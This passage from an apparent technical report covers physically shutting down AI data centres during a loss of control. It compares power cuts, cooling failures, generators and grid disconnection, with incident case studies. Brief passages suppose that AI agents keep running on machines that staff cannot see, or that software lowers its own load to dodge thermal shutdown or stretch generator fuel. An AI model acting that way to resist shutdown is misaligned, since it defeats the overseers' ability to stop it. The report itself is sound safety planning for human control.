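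Some training jobs include both kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, some machines run copies of the model while others update its weights. Cutting power to the machines that update the weights stops the learning, but agents on the other machines may continue the tasks they already have. If the agents are the danger, the machines running them should lose power first.

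Staff also have to find the right racks. Scheduling software assigns jobs to machines and can move them at any time, so a printed list of jobs goes out of date quickly, and staff may not be able to trust the software's list in a loss of control. An operator can avoid this by always running its riskiest jobs in the same zone and keeping other customers out of it. If nobody knows where a dangerous job is running, staff should cut power to every zone it could be in.

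### Cloudflare's outage in March 2024

*Major data center power failure (again)*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, describes an accidental power cut at this level. Their company, Cloudflare, provides internet services and rents space in a data centre near Portland, Oregon. At 14:58 UTC on 26 March 2024, four switchboards there reportedly failed at the same time, cutting both the primary and backup power paths to Cloudflare's equipment. The grid supply, generators and UPS units still worked, but they were all upstream of the failed switchboards.

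The initial investigation identified breaker settings as one contributing cause. The breakers were set to trip at too low a current for the equipment they served, and when one or more tripped, the remaining boards failed in a cascade. The same could happen during a deliberate power cut. If a technician opens one busway in the model hall, its partner takes over the full load of 25 racks, about 3,600 amperes. If the partner's breaker is set too low, it trips too and stops a job that was supposed to keep running.

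By 15:05, seven minutes after the power failed, Cloudflare's customer dashboard and APIs were working normally. More than 100 databases had moved to other sites automatically. Prince and colleagues say that restoring the data centre took about 10 hours, compared with 72 hours after an outage at the same site in November 2023. The analytics service, which still depended on that site, didn't fully recover until later in the day.

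Cloudflare had spent the months between the two outages preparing its services to survive the loss of this data centre. An AI service prepared in a similar way would also survive a deliberate power cut. To stop the service, the developer has to order a shutdown at every site that could take over, and staff at those sites need to act before the service moves there.

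## Why cutting the cooling is a poor way to stop the machines

Stopping the pumps or chillers is a poor substitute for cutting the power. Processors shut themselves down when they get too hot, so many of the computers in a hall will eventually stop. But when an AI cloud company lost its chilled water in August 2026, racks took more than two hours to start tripping, and about two thirds of the region's virtual machines kept running throughout.

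Anyone who cuts the cooling also has to disable its backups. The model hall sends about 43 MW of heat into liquid, which would require 24 of the 1.8 MW coolant distribution units (CDUs) that GIGABYTE specifies, each with two power feeds. Stopping every pump would therefore mean opening 48 breakers, while opening 32 cuts power to the racks. Stopping the cooling plant outside the hall takes fewer switches, but a second source may take over. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US, a major leak in a cooling-tower loop warmed some racks until a backup supply of chilled water started.

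### Alarm, slower clocks, shutdown

*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) estimates the temperature of a chip with a simple formula:

chip temperature = coolant supply temperature + (heat × thermal resistance)

Thermal resistance is how many degrees hotter than its coolant a chip runs for each watt of heat. A 1 kW processor with an assumed resistance of 0.03 °C per watt runs 30 °C hotter than its coolant. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives 27 °C as a typical coolant temperature, so this processor would run at 57 °C. With the 45 °C coolant that a Vera Rubin rack accepts, it would run at 75 °C. With an assumed limit of 90 °C, the margin shrinks from 33 °C to 15 °C. A hall that uses warm water to save on chillers therefore has less time before its processors reach their limit when the cooling fails.

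The formula applies to steady flow. If a pump slows down, the thermal resistance rises too, so the chip heats up faster than one would expect from the coolant temperature.

The equipment normally responds to rising temperature in three steps:

1. Sensors on the chips and in the coolant or air raise an alarm. The job continues at full speed.
2. The processors lower their clock speed, which reduces their power draw and heat. The job continues more slowly.
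3. At a higher limit, the processor or server turns itself off. In most processors a hardware circuit triggers this thermal shutdown, so it doesn't depend on the operating system.

Throttling makes it harder to shut machines down by overheating them. A 120 kW rack that slows to a quarter of its power gives off 30 kW, and the remaining cooling may be enough to keep it running at that level. Software that deliberately reduces its own load has the same effect.

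Thermal shutdown can be quick when a chip has almost no cooling. *Cobalt* (2018), about a computer for a Dutch radio telescope, describes air-cooled graphics processors in a case with poor airflow. They idled at about 70 °C, and under load they overheated and switched off before the engineers could get useful test results. Temporary baffles made from cardboard and duct tape solved the problem.

### The heat balance for one rack

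The time that water takes to warm up depends on its mass, the heat it can hold and the power going into it:

time = mass × specific heat × temperature rise ÷ power

Suppose each rack in the model hall has 100 kg of water circulating through it, and the building's water loop stops removing heat while the pumps keep running. Water has a specific heat of 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree, so the rack's 120,000 watts of heat would warm the water by 20 °C in 100 × 4,186 × 20 ÷ 120,000, or about 70 seconds.

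This assumes that the water mixes evenly, that all 120 kW goes into it and that the metal absorbs nothing. If air carries away 10% of the heat, the time increases to about 78 seconds. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* uses a fuller heat balance that includes the heat held in the processors, cold plates and copper pipework and subtracts the heat lost to the room. In its example, six racks share one CDU, so all six would start warming at once if that unit stopped.

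A 20 °C rise in water temperature won't necessarily stop the computers. Water that starts at 27 °C would reach only 47 °C after 70 seconds, and *iDataCool* (2013) describes a water-cooled cluster that could run at maximum load with the water in its racks at 60 to 70 °C. Today's AI processors produce much more heat per chip and probably can't tolerate water that hot, but the example shows why an operator can't name one coolant temperature at which every computer stops.

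If the pumps also stop, the water elsewhere in the rack absorbs little of the heat, and each processor heats the small amount of water in its own cold plate. A 1 kW processor, for example, might have a cold plate made of 500 g of copper and holding 50 g of water.

| What absorbs the heat | Power | Time to warm by 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg of circulating water | 120 kW | 70 seconds |
| Copper cold plate and the water in it | 1 kW | 8 seconds |
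| Water in the cold plate alone | 1 kW | 4 seconds |

At that rate, water starting at 45 °C would reach 100 °C in about 22 seconds if the processor neither slowed down nor switched off. Natural circulation in the pipes would delay this a little.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) makes a similar calculation for computing modules in space. A 25 kg module producing 5 kW warms by about 0.4 °C per second after losing its cooling and uses up a 25 °C margin in about a minute. The paper concludes that the protection system must cut the power within a few seconds, because moving the work elsewhere is too slow to save the chips. The estimate assumes the heat spreads over the whole module, so the processors would heat up faster.

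These times are calculated. To measure one, the owner should stop the flow to one loaded rack before customers move in, with someone ready to cut its power, and record when each protection acts.

Stopping only the chillers is far slower. A tank holding 1,000 tonnes of chilled water could absorb the model hall's 43 MW for about 16 minutes while warming by 10 °C. The racks might run at full speed throughout.

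### Nebius, August 2026

Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) is the best public record of an AI site losing its cooling. Nebius, an AI cloud company, rents space from a facility operator. On 19 August, a storm disabled the chilled-water loop at one of its sites and the building management system that should have reported the failure.

| Time since the cooling stopped | What happened |
|---|---|
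| 45 minutes | Dashboards showed rising temperatures, but no alarm sounded |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | Over-temperature alerts from AI processors began to accumulate |
| 1 hour 45 minutes | An automatic page reached the engineers on call |
| 2 hours 10 to 30 minutes | Rack power systems tripped, and air entering the equipment peaked at 58.5 °C |
| 2 hours 45 minutes | The facility operator switched the cooling to manual |
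| 3 hours 15 minutes | Staff confirmed the first drop in temperature |

Heat interrupted only about a third of the virtual machines, and nobody chose which ones. The racks that tripped included those with the network gateways, so the region lost its outside connections for about two hours. Machines that still had power could partly communicate with each other, and much of the monitoring data was missing.

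In a loss of control, if the gateways failed while some machines survived, AI agents could keep working on those machines while staff elsewhere could neither see them nor send them commands. The failure would prevent the agents from reaching the internet through those gateways, but an operator could do this deliberately by disconnecting the network. Air at 58.5 °C also endangers a technician who has to enter and open breakers by hand.

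The shutdown was also temporary. After staff restored power to the racks, Nebius' software automatically tried to restart the interrupted virtual machines, and about a third of the attempts succeeded.

Two hours is not a safe estimate for other halls, because Nebius doesn't give the heat load. Suppose the model hall contains 10,000 cubic metres of air, which weighs about 12 tonnes. The 4.8 MW that its racks release into the room could warm that air by 20 °C in 50 seconds if nothing else absorbed heat. Walls, floors and equipment would slow the warming considerably, but a hall full of 120 kW racks may overheat much sooner than the Nebius hall did.

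### Amazon, CME and Azure

Equipment in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in Northern Virginia began losing power at 4:20 pm Pacific time on 7 May 2026. According to AWS's updates, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), servers shut down automatically once temperatures exceeded their operating limits. By 5:06 pm AWS had moved traffic for most of its services to other sites. It restored power to some of the equipment by 9:12 pm, but did not get cooling capacity back to its earlier level until 1:50 pm the next day, 21 and a half hours after the first failures.

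Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange and AWS customer, says in *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) that several chillers failed at 4:20 pm Pacific, the same minute that AWS gives for the first server failures. The chillers probably failed somewhat earlier, so we can't tell from these times how long the servers lasted without cooling. Nearly all trading on Coinbase stopped at 4:48 pm.

Coinbase's trading engine ran on five servers that it had placed close together in that building. Three went down at 6:29 pm, more than two hours after the first failures. Coinbase writes that AWS "terminated" them, which could mean that either the heat or AWS's staff stopped them. In either case, the cooling failure affected neighbouring servers at very different times, even though they did the same job.

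At the Chicago-area data centre that serves CME Group, a large derivatives exchange, the cooling failed while the power stayed on. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that staff and contractors for the owner, CyrusOne, had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded, and CME says the first attempts to fix it made the problem worse and several chillers then failed. Trading stopped for more than ten hours on 28 November 2025.

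The trouble had started about 12 hours before the outage, and CyrusOne first warned clients at 4:19 am on 27 November, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that temperatures inside passed 38 °C. CME had a backup site near New York but didn't switch to it because, based on the information it had, it expected a short outage. The gradual failure made the decision harder. An operator who cut the cooling to stop an AI system would have the same difficulty telling when, or whether, the machines would stop.

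In an older case, on 29 September 2017, a fire-suppression system at a Microsoft Azure data centre in northern Europe released its gas by accident during maintenance. The air handlers shut down automatically, as designed. Microsoft restored them in about 35 minutes, but by then parts of the room had overheated. Some servers shut down or restarted to prevent damage, and others did not shut down cleanly. Customers had problems for about seven hours. A fire system that stops the cooling air but leaves the racks powered can therefore cause a disorderly shutdown even when there is no fire.

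Partial shutdowns are common in smaller clusters too. CHTC's *[HPC] Down nodes due to cooling outage* (2026), a notice from a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin, reports that a cooling failure in August took down most of the machines in one cluster. Staff had all the affected machines running again the same day.

### Operators cut computing to save the cooling

When cooling fails, operators try to switch off computers before they overheat and shut down on their own. During a cooling fault on 20 November, CoreWeave, another AI cloud company, powered down some of its computing to reduce the heat, according to a company notice quoted in outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026). When Nebius considered doing the same in August, about a quarter of the affected servers had already shut down. Nebius now plans a written procedure that sets out when to reduce the load and who is responsible.

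Relying on heat can also damage equipment. CoreWeave lost both grid supplies at the same site on 22 October 2026, which also disrupted cooling. According to the notices reproduced in Pingoru's *CoreWeave Outage History* (2026), some racks had an emergency power-off and others had a "cooling related hardware issue" that needed servicing before staff could turn them on again. CoreWeave restarted its air-cooled machines before its liquid-cooled ones, and some racks still needed work on their coolant almost a day after the power failed. The notices don't separate the effects of heat from those of the power loss, so they are evidence of a risk, not a measured failure rate. Nebius also had machines in repair for several days.

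Cutting the cooling stops machines unevenly, may damage them, and works only if their thermal protections work. An emergency power-off (EPO) that also isolates the rack batteries takes about a tenth of a second and doesn't depend on where the hottest chips are.

### Leaks that switch off a rack

Liquid-cooled racks have one cooling-related protection, leak detection, that does cut the power quickly. A common type of leak sensor is a cable or strip with two separated conductors. Liquid that bridges them lets a small current flow, which a controller registers as a leak. Engineers place the sensors where coolant is likely to collect, such as under pipe joints and at the bottom of a compute tray. A drop in pressure or flow can also reveal a leak, including one in a place the sensors don't cover.

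In NVIDIA's recommended response, described in the previous section, software switches off the rack's DC supply before the building system opens the breakers and closes the liquid valves. The order matters because closing the valves first would stop the coolant flow to a rack still drawing 120 kW, and the cold plates could absorb its heat for only a few seconds.

The result is a small EPO that automatically cuts power to one rack. But the management network and the rack batteries are weak points for it, as they are for NVIDIA's other remote power commands, and it won't stop a dangerous job if the rack is dry.

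An owner could add a wired input to the leak controller so that staff can trigger the same sequence by hand. This would be useful for stopping a single rack, provided the signal also isolates the battery. Pouring water on a sensor is a bad way to trigger the sequence, because it puts liquid near live conductors and the software may not act until several sensors detect a leak.

Some sites handle the response manually. FAS Research Computing's *Shutdown nodes in 8A14, 8A16 and 8A18* describes a cooling leak at Harvard that left three racks without power or water. Staff visited several times, and the partial outage lasted just over 90 hours. Finding and repairing a leak can therefore take far longer than isolating it.

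### When the power and the pumps stop together

A button that stops the pumps at the same moment as the racks generally won't burn out the hot chips, though many people worry that it will. A processor stops producing heat as soon as it loses power, and because it was the hottest part of the cooling path, its remaining heat flows into the cooler metal and water around it.

If the chip and metal lid of the same 1 kW processor together weigh 100 g, hold heat about as well as copper, and are 30 °C hotter than the plate, their excess heat is about 1,150 joules, slightly more than the processor produces in one second. Spreading through the plate and its water, this heat warms them by less than 3 °C. Nearby parts that normally run cooler may warm slightly as the temperatures even out, but the processor only cools.

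A shutdown button is dangerous if it stops the pumps while batteries keep the racks running. A rack with five of the battery shelves described earlier can draw 120 kW for four minutes, producing 28.8 million joules of heat, enough to warm 100 kg of cooling water by 69 °C. With the pumps off, the water would not circulate, and the cold plates would overheat within seconds. The thermal protections should then slow the processors or turn them off, but every rack would depend on those protections working.

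### Keeping the pumps running after a cut

The pumps should normally keep running after an intentional power cut, even though a rack with no power hardly needs cooling. The person who pressed the button doesn't yet know whether every rack has stopped. One may still be running on a battery or a feed missing from the drawings, and circulating coolant protects it while staff check.

A lightly loaded rack can last about 20 minutes on its batteries, so the pumps should run for at least that long and until staff have confirmed that the racks are off. This doesn't take much energy. If each of the model hall's 24 CDUs uses 15 kW (an assumed figure), together they draw 360 kW, which comes to 120 kWh over 20 minutes.

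The chillers can stop much sooner. If all 400 racks ran down full batteries, they would release about 3.2 MWh of heat into the cooling system, which would warm a 1,000-tonne store of water by less than 3 °C. This works only if the pumps between that water and the CDUs also stay on, and they need power in addition to the 360 kW.

The pumps need a small UPS of their own, with separate breakers, fed from a point that the racks' EPO doesn't disconnect. If they shared the racks' UPS, the signal that shuts down the racks would also stop the pumps, and a UPS fault could stop the cooling while some racks still had power. The second problem occurred at Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), where a UPS fault shut down all the chillers and water pumps, the data centre overheated, and staff began switching off computers to reduce the heat. The laboratory had three sets of cooling equipment and at first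 couldn't explain why all three had stopped, so a hall's owner should test the pumps' power supply and not rely on spares.

Staff do sometimes need to stop the cooling. After a leak, they should stop the flow to the affected rack or row once its power is off. In a fire or an electrical rescue, the incident commander may want the pumps off as well as the racks. The code's separate disconnect for air conditioning may stop the pumps anyway, if the local authority treats them as part of that system. The pumps therefore need their own marked control next to the one for the racks.

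The choice is harder in a loss of control if the racks are still computing on batteries and nobody can isolate them. Running the pumps protects the hardware but lets the job continue until the batteries are empty. Stopping the pumps might slow or shut down the processors within seconds, but could ruin some of them. An incident lead could reasonably accept that risk if a few more minutes of computing might cause serious harm, but should send someone to disconnect the batteries at the same time.

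## Disconnecting the site from the grid and from its own generators

Opening the breaker between a site and the grid usually leaves its computers running on backup power. On 22 July 2026, a transmission line failed in Northern Virginia, and data centres drawing about 3,800 MW disconnected from the grid without warning. PJM reports that they switched to backup generation. Shutting down a site by disconnecting it therefore requires disabling its own power sources too, preferably before cutting the grid supply.

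### What happens after the grid breaker opens

Suppose someone disconnects the model hall from the grid. The racks draw 48 MW and the cooling about 7 MW, for a total of 55 MW. The assumptions in the table are that the generators start in ten seconds, the UPS batteries last five minutes at full load and the tanks hold enough fuel for 24 hours.

| Time since the breaker opened | If the generators are ready | If staff have disabled the generators |
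|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | UPS batteries carry the racks | UPS batteries carry the racks |
| 10 seconds | Generators start | UPS batteries carry the racks |
| 1 minute | Generators carry the racks and cooling | UPS batteries carry the racks |
| 5 minutes | Generators carry the racks and cooling | UPS batteries run out, and racks without their own batteries stop |
| 24 hours | Tanks run dry unless a tanker has arrived | The hall is still off |

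A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the hall would use about 13,750 litres an hour. A 30,000-litre tanker would keep it running for a little over two more hours. Blocking fuel deliveries would eventually stop the racks, but far too late for an emergency, and software could make the fuel last several days by reducing the load.

Switching the grid supply off and on doesn't help shut the site down. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *Incident Review* describes a control scheme that counts voltage disturbances. After a set number, typically three within a minute, the data centre moves to its backup supply and stays there until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand. Repeated interruptions could therefore leave the whole campus running on its own generators.

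### The order that works

Staff should disable the generators while the grid is still supplying the site. The racks keep running normally during the first two steps below, so staff can check their work and reverse it if someone withdraws the order.

1. **Prevent the standby generators from starting.** The owner's facilities staff set each generator's controller to "off" and open its output breaker, so that a generator that starts anyway can't feed the hall.
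2. **Isolate permanent generation and large site batteries.** Staff open the breakers between these sources and the site's switchgear. If another company owns the power plant, its control room may have to do this.
3. **Open the grid supply.** Site staff can open the customer's main breaker. The utility can open its own breaker upstream, often remotely.
4. **Disconnect the UPS batteries.** Site staff open the battery breakers or the UPS output. Rack batteries still need a separate stop signal.

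If staff can safely reach the UPS rooms, they should disconnect the batteries before cutting the grid supply. Racks without their own batteries then stop as soon as the grid supply is cut, instead of running for another five minutes. The third step also cuts power to the cooling plant, which is another reason to give the coolant pumps their own UPS.

The first step, blocking the generators from starting, can take the longest. The model hall needs 19 generators of 3 MW each, not counting spares, and the campus needs 190. At a minute each, one person would need 19 minutes for the hall and more than three hours for the campus. A single wired switch that blocks every generator would save most of that time. It should have a key and an alarm, because if someone left it on by mistake, the next power cut would stop the whole site.

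Some sites have a rotary UPS that combines the UPS and the standby generator in one machine. A flywheel supplies power until a clutch connects a diesel engine. Staff have to block the engine from starting and open the machine's output breaker, or it will power the racks for as long as it has fuel.

The emergency power-off (EPO) or the UPS output breakers can stop a single hall much faster than the full sequence. The full sequence suits a fire that keeps staff from reaching the hall's own breakers, or a campus-wide loss of control in which staff don't trust the controls in the halls.

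### Sites with their own power plant

Permanent generation is "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the utility's meter. The more of the site's power it provides, the less of that power the utility can cut off by opening its breaker.

Suppose the model campus draws 550 MW including cooling. If its own gas turbines can supply all of that, the halls will keep running as before when the utility cuts power. If the turbines can supply only 275 MW, that is enough to run five halls at full speed or all ten at about half speed. The site's controls would have to shed the excess load quickly to keep the turbines from tripping. A badly prepared site might shut down completely, but a shutdown plan should not rely on that.

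When staff open the breaker of a loaded turbine, the turbine's controls have to cut the fuel before the shaft spins too fast. Fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, are usually installed as many small units, so opening the breaker on their combined output is quicker than stopping each one. A large battery stays charged after staff isolate it, so its terminals remain dangerous. Closing the site's gas valve would stop the fuel cells and most turbines, but some turbines can also burn stored diesel, and a battery might carry the load for hours.

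Fire crews may not have the plans for a power plant that serves a data centre. The fire chief of Norwich Township, Ohio, says that a state law to speed up private power projects has left first responders without critical planning information about a new fuel-cell plant serving an Amazon data centre (FireRescue1, *‘Trade secrets’ limit Ohio first responders' access to Amazon data center power*, 2026).

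To isolate the fuel cells, a crew needs a map of the breakers and gas valves, a list of what stays live after each one opens or closes, and the operator's telephone number. It doesn't need the fuel cells' design, so the owner could provide all of this without revealing a trade secret, and a regulator could require the owner to do so before the plant starts running.

### The OVH fire in Strasbourg

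On 10 March 2021 a fire destroyed a data centre belonging to the French cloud company OVH. The main account is *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, the French government's bureau for investigating industrial accidents. The site had two 20 kV grid lines, diesel generators and rooms of lead batteries. The fire began almost simultaneously in a UPS and in the batteries connected to it, in separate rooms on the ground floor of building SBG2. The bureau couldn't establish the cause.

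A guard and two technicians were on duty, and they evacuated the building within four minutes of the alarm. The first fire crew saw electric arcs in the power room. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* quotes the fire service describing arcs more than a metre long around the room's outer door. The crew couldn't safely use large amounts of water until someone cut the power.

| Time | What happened, according to BEA-RI |
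|---|---|
| 00:35 | The fire alarm sounds |
| 00:42 | OVH calls the fire service |
| 00:52 | The fire service alerts the electricity utility |
| 00:59 | The first crew arrives |
| 01:13 | OVH cuts the backup supplies to SBG2 |
| 01:27 | The utility's team arrives |
| 01:28 | OVH cuts the backup supplies to the other three buildings |
| 01:50 | The utility cuts the grid supply remotely at a substation upstream |
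| 02:14 | SBG2, now completely ablaze, still has current |
| 02:30 | The site is electrically safe, by the bureau's estimate |
| 03:28 | There is no longer any current on the site |

The fire service's report appears to contradict this. *OVH data center fire (2021) report* (Donelan, 2022) relays a summary saying that the site had no general cut-off device, that the utility arrived at 01:20 and had difficulty cutting the power, and that the supply was effectively disconnected at 03:28. Even then, there was current in the UPS inverters. DCD's *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters* puts the substation cut at 01:30, although the bureau's report gives 01:50.

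Considering each power source separately resolves most of the disagreement. At 01:13 and 01:28, OVH was disabling its backup supplies, including generators that would otherwise have started when the grid supply failed. The grid stayed connected until 01:50, and the batteries kept supplying current after that. The utility estimated that they would last about 20 minutes, which is consistent with the current that firefighters found at 02:14.

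The bureau gives both 02:30 and 03:28 as the time the site became safe, and the fire service reports current in the inverters at 03:28. Perhaps the crews received confirmation at 03:28 that the external supply was off, while some UPS equipment still held a charge. The correct time is unclear from the reports, so it would be wrong to cite 01:50 as the time the site became safe to touch.

OVH disabled its generators before the utility cut the grid supply, which was the right order. The process still took too long, for several reasons. The site had no main switch that people could reach during the fire, and its own substations were close to the burning building. The utility's staff couldn't work on the substation that fed SBG2 because it belonged to OVH. They also couldn't get permission to cut the supply at the customer's substation, because of the fire. They cut it at the substation upstream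 instead, 52 minutes after the first order to cut the power. Nobody on site knew how long the batteries would last.

Cutting the power faster might have limited the damage, but probably wouldn't have saved SBG2 by itself. The building had wooden floors, openings that let air and smoke through, and no automatic extinguishing system. The nearby water supply was inadequate, so the crews had to wait for a fireboat, which arrived at 02:57. They put the fire out at 10:02. Nobody was hurt, but the fire also destroyed four of the 12 rooms in a neighbouring building. At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable.

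BEA-RI told OVH to write and practise procedures for making the electrical installations safe. In its reply, OVH (2022) said it had revised the instructions for cutting power at its sites and invited local fire services to inspect them. It was also working on remote cut-offs for separate zones, so that an emergency in one would not shut down customers in the others.

### What a sudden cut does to the grid

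Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If a large load disappears, the turbines briefly receive more mechanical power than the grid takes from them. The extra energy makes them spin faster, so the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 Hz (50 Hz in Europe).

Voltage also rises, because less voltage is lost along transmission lines when they carry less current. Operators use capacitor banks to support the voltage in areas with heavy demand, and these continue to raise it after the demand has gone.

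NERC's review of the loss of 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Virginia on 10 July 2024 measured the rise in both frequency and voltage. A failed lightning arrester and the grid's automatic attempts to restore the line caused six faults in 82 seconds. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third voltage dip, mostly because the data centres' equipment counts dips and disconnects at the third, and didn't return for hours. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above nominal, and operators switched off capacitors to lower it. NERC says neither rise threatened the grid, but warns that larger losses of load could.

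The 48 MW model hall draws only about 3% as much power as the load that disappeared in that event. If frequency rises in proportion to the lost load, the 2024 measurement gives these rough figures for a shutdown on the same grid:

| Load that disappears | Power | Estimated frequency rise |
|---|---|---|
| One model hall | 48 MW | 0.0015 Hz |
| The campus's racks | 480 MW | 0.015 Hz |
| The July 2024 data centres | 1,500 MW | 0.047 Hz (measured) |

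The frequency would rise more on a smaller grid. The estimate also doesn't cover voltage, which depends heavily on the local lines and could be a problem near a campus even if the frequency barely changes.

The July 2026 event shows how such a problem can spread. A first group of data centres, using 2,970 MW, disconnected from the grid after the line fault. The voltage then rose, causing data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, against the 30 allowed, and reported no significant effect on reliability. But a sudden shutdown at one campus could also raise the voltage and cause neighbouring sites to switch to their generators.

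To shut down a single hall, staff should cut the power and call the utility afterwards. Before shutting down an entire campus, they should warn the utility's control room if the emergency leaves time. They can also stop the halls one after another, using each hall's EPO, and open the grid breaker last, when little load remains. At 30-second intervals, the tenth hall would stop four and a half minutes after the first. If people are in danger, staff shouldn't delay cutting the power to protect the grid.

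### Limits on sudden load loss

ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, says losing more than 3,200 MW of load at once could destabilise the grid's frequency. That is the rack load of nearly seven model campuses. ERCOT has identified four groups of large loads that could each drop more than this after a disturbance if every site in the group were running at its full approved capacity. None of the groups uses that much yet, but ERCOT may restrict their operation if they approach it. In June, ERCOT (2026) proposed making 3,200 MW the maximum load loss that planners may allow from a single event.

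New "ride-through" rules in Texas require large computing sites to stay connected to the grid during certain voltage and frequency disturbances. The state's utility commission approved them on 9 July, and they took effect on 1 August, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026) says some older facilities are exempt but may have to reduce their demand at times. Utility Dive reports that the rules don't immediately penalise a site that fails to ride through a disturbance.

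Industry objects to the cost, which a representative of large power users estimates at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. That would be $24 million to $48 million for the model hall's racks and ten times as much for the campus. This is an opponent's estimate, and the cost would depend on the equipment a site already has.

National standards will take longer. US federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit a first set by 31 December 2026, but PJM doesn't expect the ride-through requirements until 2027. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, gives NERC's draft threshold as a combined load of 20 MW connected at 60 kV or above, including at least 1 MW of computing. The model campus would qualify. Meanwhile, NERC is collecting information on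 current practice, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Development*.

These rules deal with sites that disconnect from the grid automatically when its voltage or frequency changes. They don't appear to prevent an operator from deliberately shutting down a hall in an emergency. They also don't give a utility a way to stop the computers, because the generators can still start if the grid supply fails completely.

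### Powers to cut off large customers

Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) covers customers that use at least 75 MW at one site. Those that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility cut their demand when ERCOT orders blackouts to protect the grid. In an energy emergency, ERCOT can also require customers with large backup plants to run them or reduce demand. The law would cover the model campus but not a single 48 MW hall on its own site.

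The federal government can also intervene. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators during a heatwave, to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the department emergency powers over electricity supply, but the law is meant to maintain supply rather than cut it off.

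A utility can also run short of power for its existing customers. The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*, citing two unnamed people, reports that Entergy warned Amazon it would have to start taking the company's Mississippi data centres off the grid at peak times. Judging by the title, Amazon responded by changing how its data centres used power.

In all three cases, the authorities want to reduce demand on the grid. A data centre can comply by running its generators while its computers work at full speed. To stop an AI system, an official would need an order that also covers the site's own power sources and requires proof that the racks have stopped. Britain's proposed ministerial powers, described earlier, are closer to such an order.

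### Using the grid to control dangerous AI

Some people who work on AI safety propose using electricity regulation to make large AI sites easier to monitor and shut down. Before connecting a site to the grid, its owner might have to disclose whether the site would train or run the most advanced models, and who its main customers were. Independent auditors could check these claims. To get more power or permission to install backup generators, the owner might also have to meet safety requirements, including having a tested way to cut the power in an emergency.

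Proponents see control over a site's electricity as an additional layer of control that might still work when rules for chips or AI companies fail. They argue that a site using hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide or move because it needs land, transformers and a grid connection, which usually takes years of planning and approval. Developers can copy a model in far less time, and smugglers can move chips across borders.

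There are precedents for utilities and governments controlling computing facilities' access to power. Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Quebec, already distinguishes between kinds of computing. It has a separate tariff for customers that use at least 50 kW of capacity for cryptocurrency mining, and can make them reduce demand to 5% of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Singapore allocates new data-centre capacity through a government application process, although its criteria concern energy, not AI safety.

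Grid operators have no expertise in judging AI models, so proponents of giving them this role suggest that a separate AI safety authority could make that judgement and the utility could act on it. Utilities already do something similar when they wait for an inspection before connecting a new building. This would work for new connections, where a few weeks' delay does little harm, but in an emergency, passing the decision between two organisations would delay the disconnection.

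Legal authority to disconnect a site is a harder problem. Two Texas industry groups have challenged ERCOT's power to set even ordinary reliability requirements for customers. ERCOT rejects their argument in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026), but E&E News reports that the dispute could go to court. If a grid operator's authority over voltage settings is in doubt, its authority to disconnect a customer over an AI model is surely weaker, and legislators would have to grant it explicitly.

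Companies could also avoid the controls by building their own power plants, moving abroad, dividing a job among smaller sites or describing AI work as ordinary cloud computing. Stricter conditions for grid connections would make private generation more attractive, which could weaken the utility's control over the sites that matter most. Any such law would have to cover behind-the-meter power plants from the start.

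Disconnecting the site also puts its other users at risk. A data centre may serve hospitals, banks or emergency services alongside an AI developer, and a cut at the grid connection affects them all. Proponents suggest that owners should classify their workloads in advance by how safely they could be interrupted. That would be useful if the electrical zones matched the classification. Otherwise, the utility could still only cut everything at once.

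There is a stronger case for regulating sites before they connect than for an emergency switch at the utility. A connection agreement could require the owner to disclose every on-site power source, install cut-offs downstream of them and test the shutdown with the fire service. The utility could refuse to connect a site that had not done this. In an emergency, trained staff at the site would operate the cut-offs, and the utility would only have to open its breaker when they asked.

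## What a sudden cut damages and who else loses service

An abrupt power cut usually breaks only a small share of the computers in a hall. The hours or days it takes to restore full service tend to cause bigger losses, often for people who have nothing to do with the fire or the AI system that prompted the cut.

### Drives and data

Hard drives have the clearest record of failing after a power loss. On 4 June 2016, severe weather cut the grid supply to several AWS buildings in Sydney, and the backup power in one of them also failed. AWS reports that some storage servers had failed drives when the power returned. Under 0.01% of the storage volumes (virtual disks) in the Availability Zone did not recover automatically, and engineers had to work through the damaged servers by hand.

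The share of servers that failed was probably higher than the share of volumes lost, because AWS keeps copies of each volume on separate servers. If 1% of servers fail at random, the chance that both servers holding a given volume fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The Sydney figure is therefore consistent with a server failure rate of up to about 1%. The rate could have been higher still in the building that lost power, because AWS counted all the volumes in the zone, including any in buildings that stayed on.

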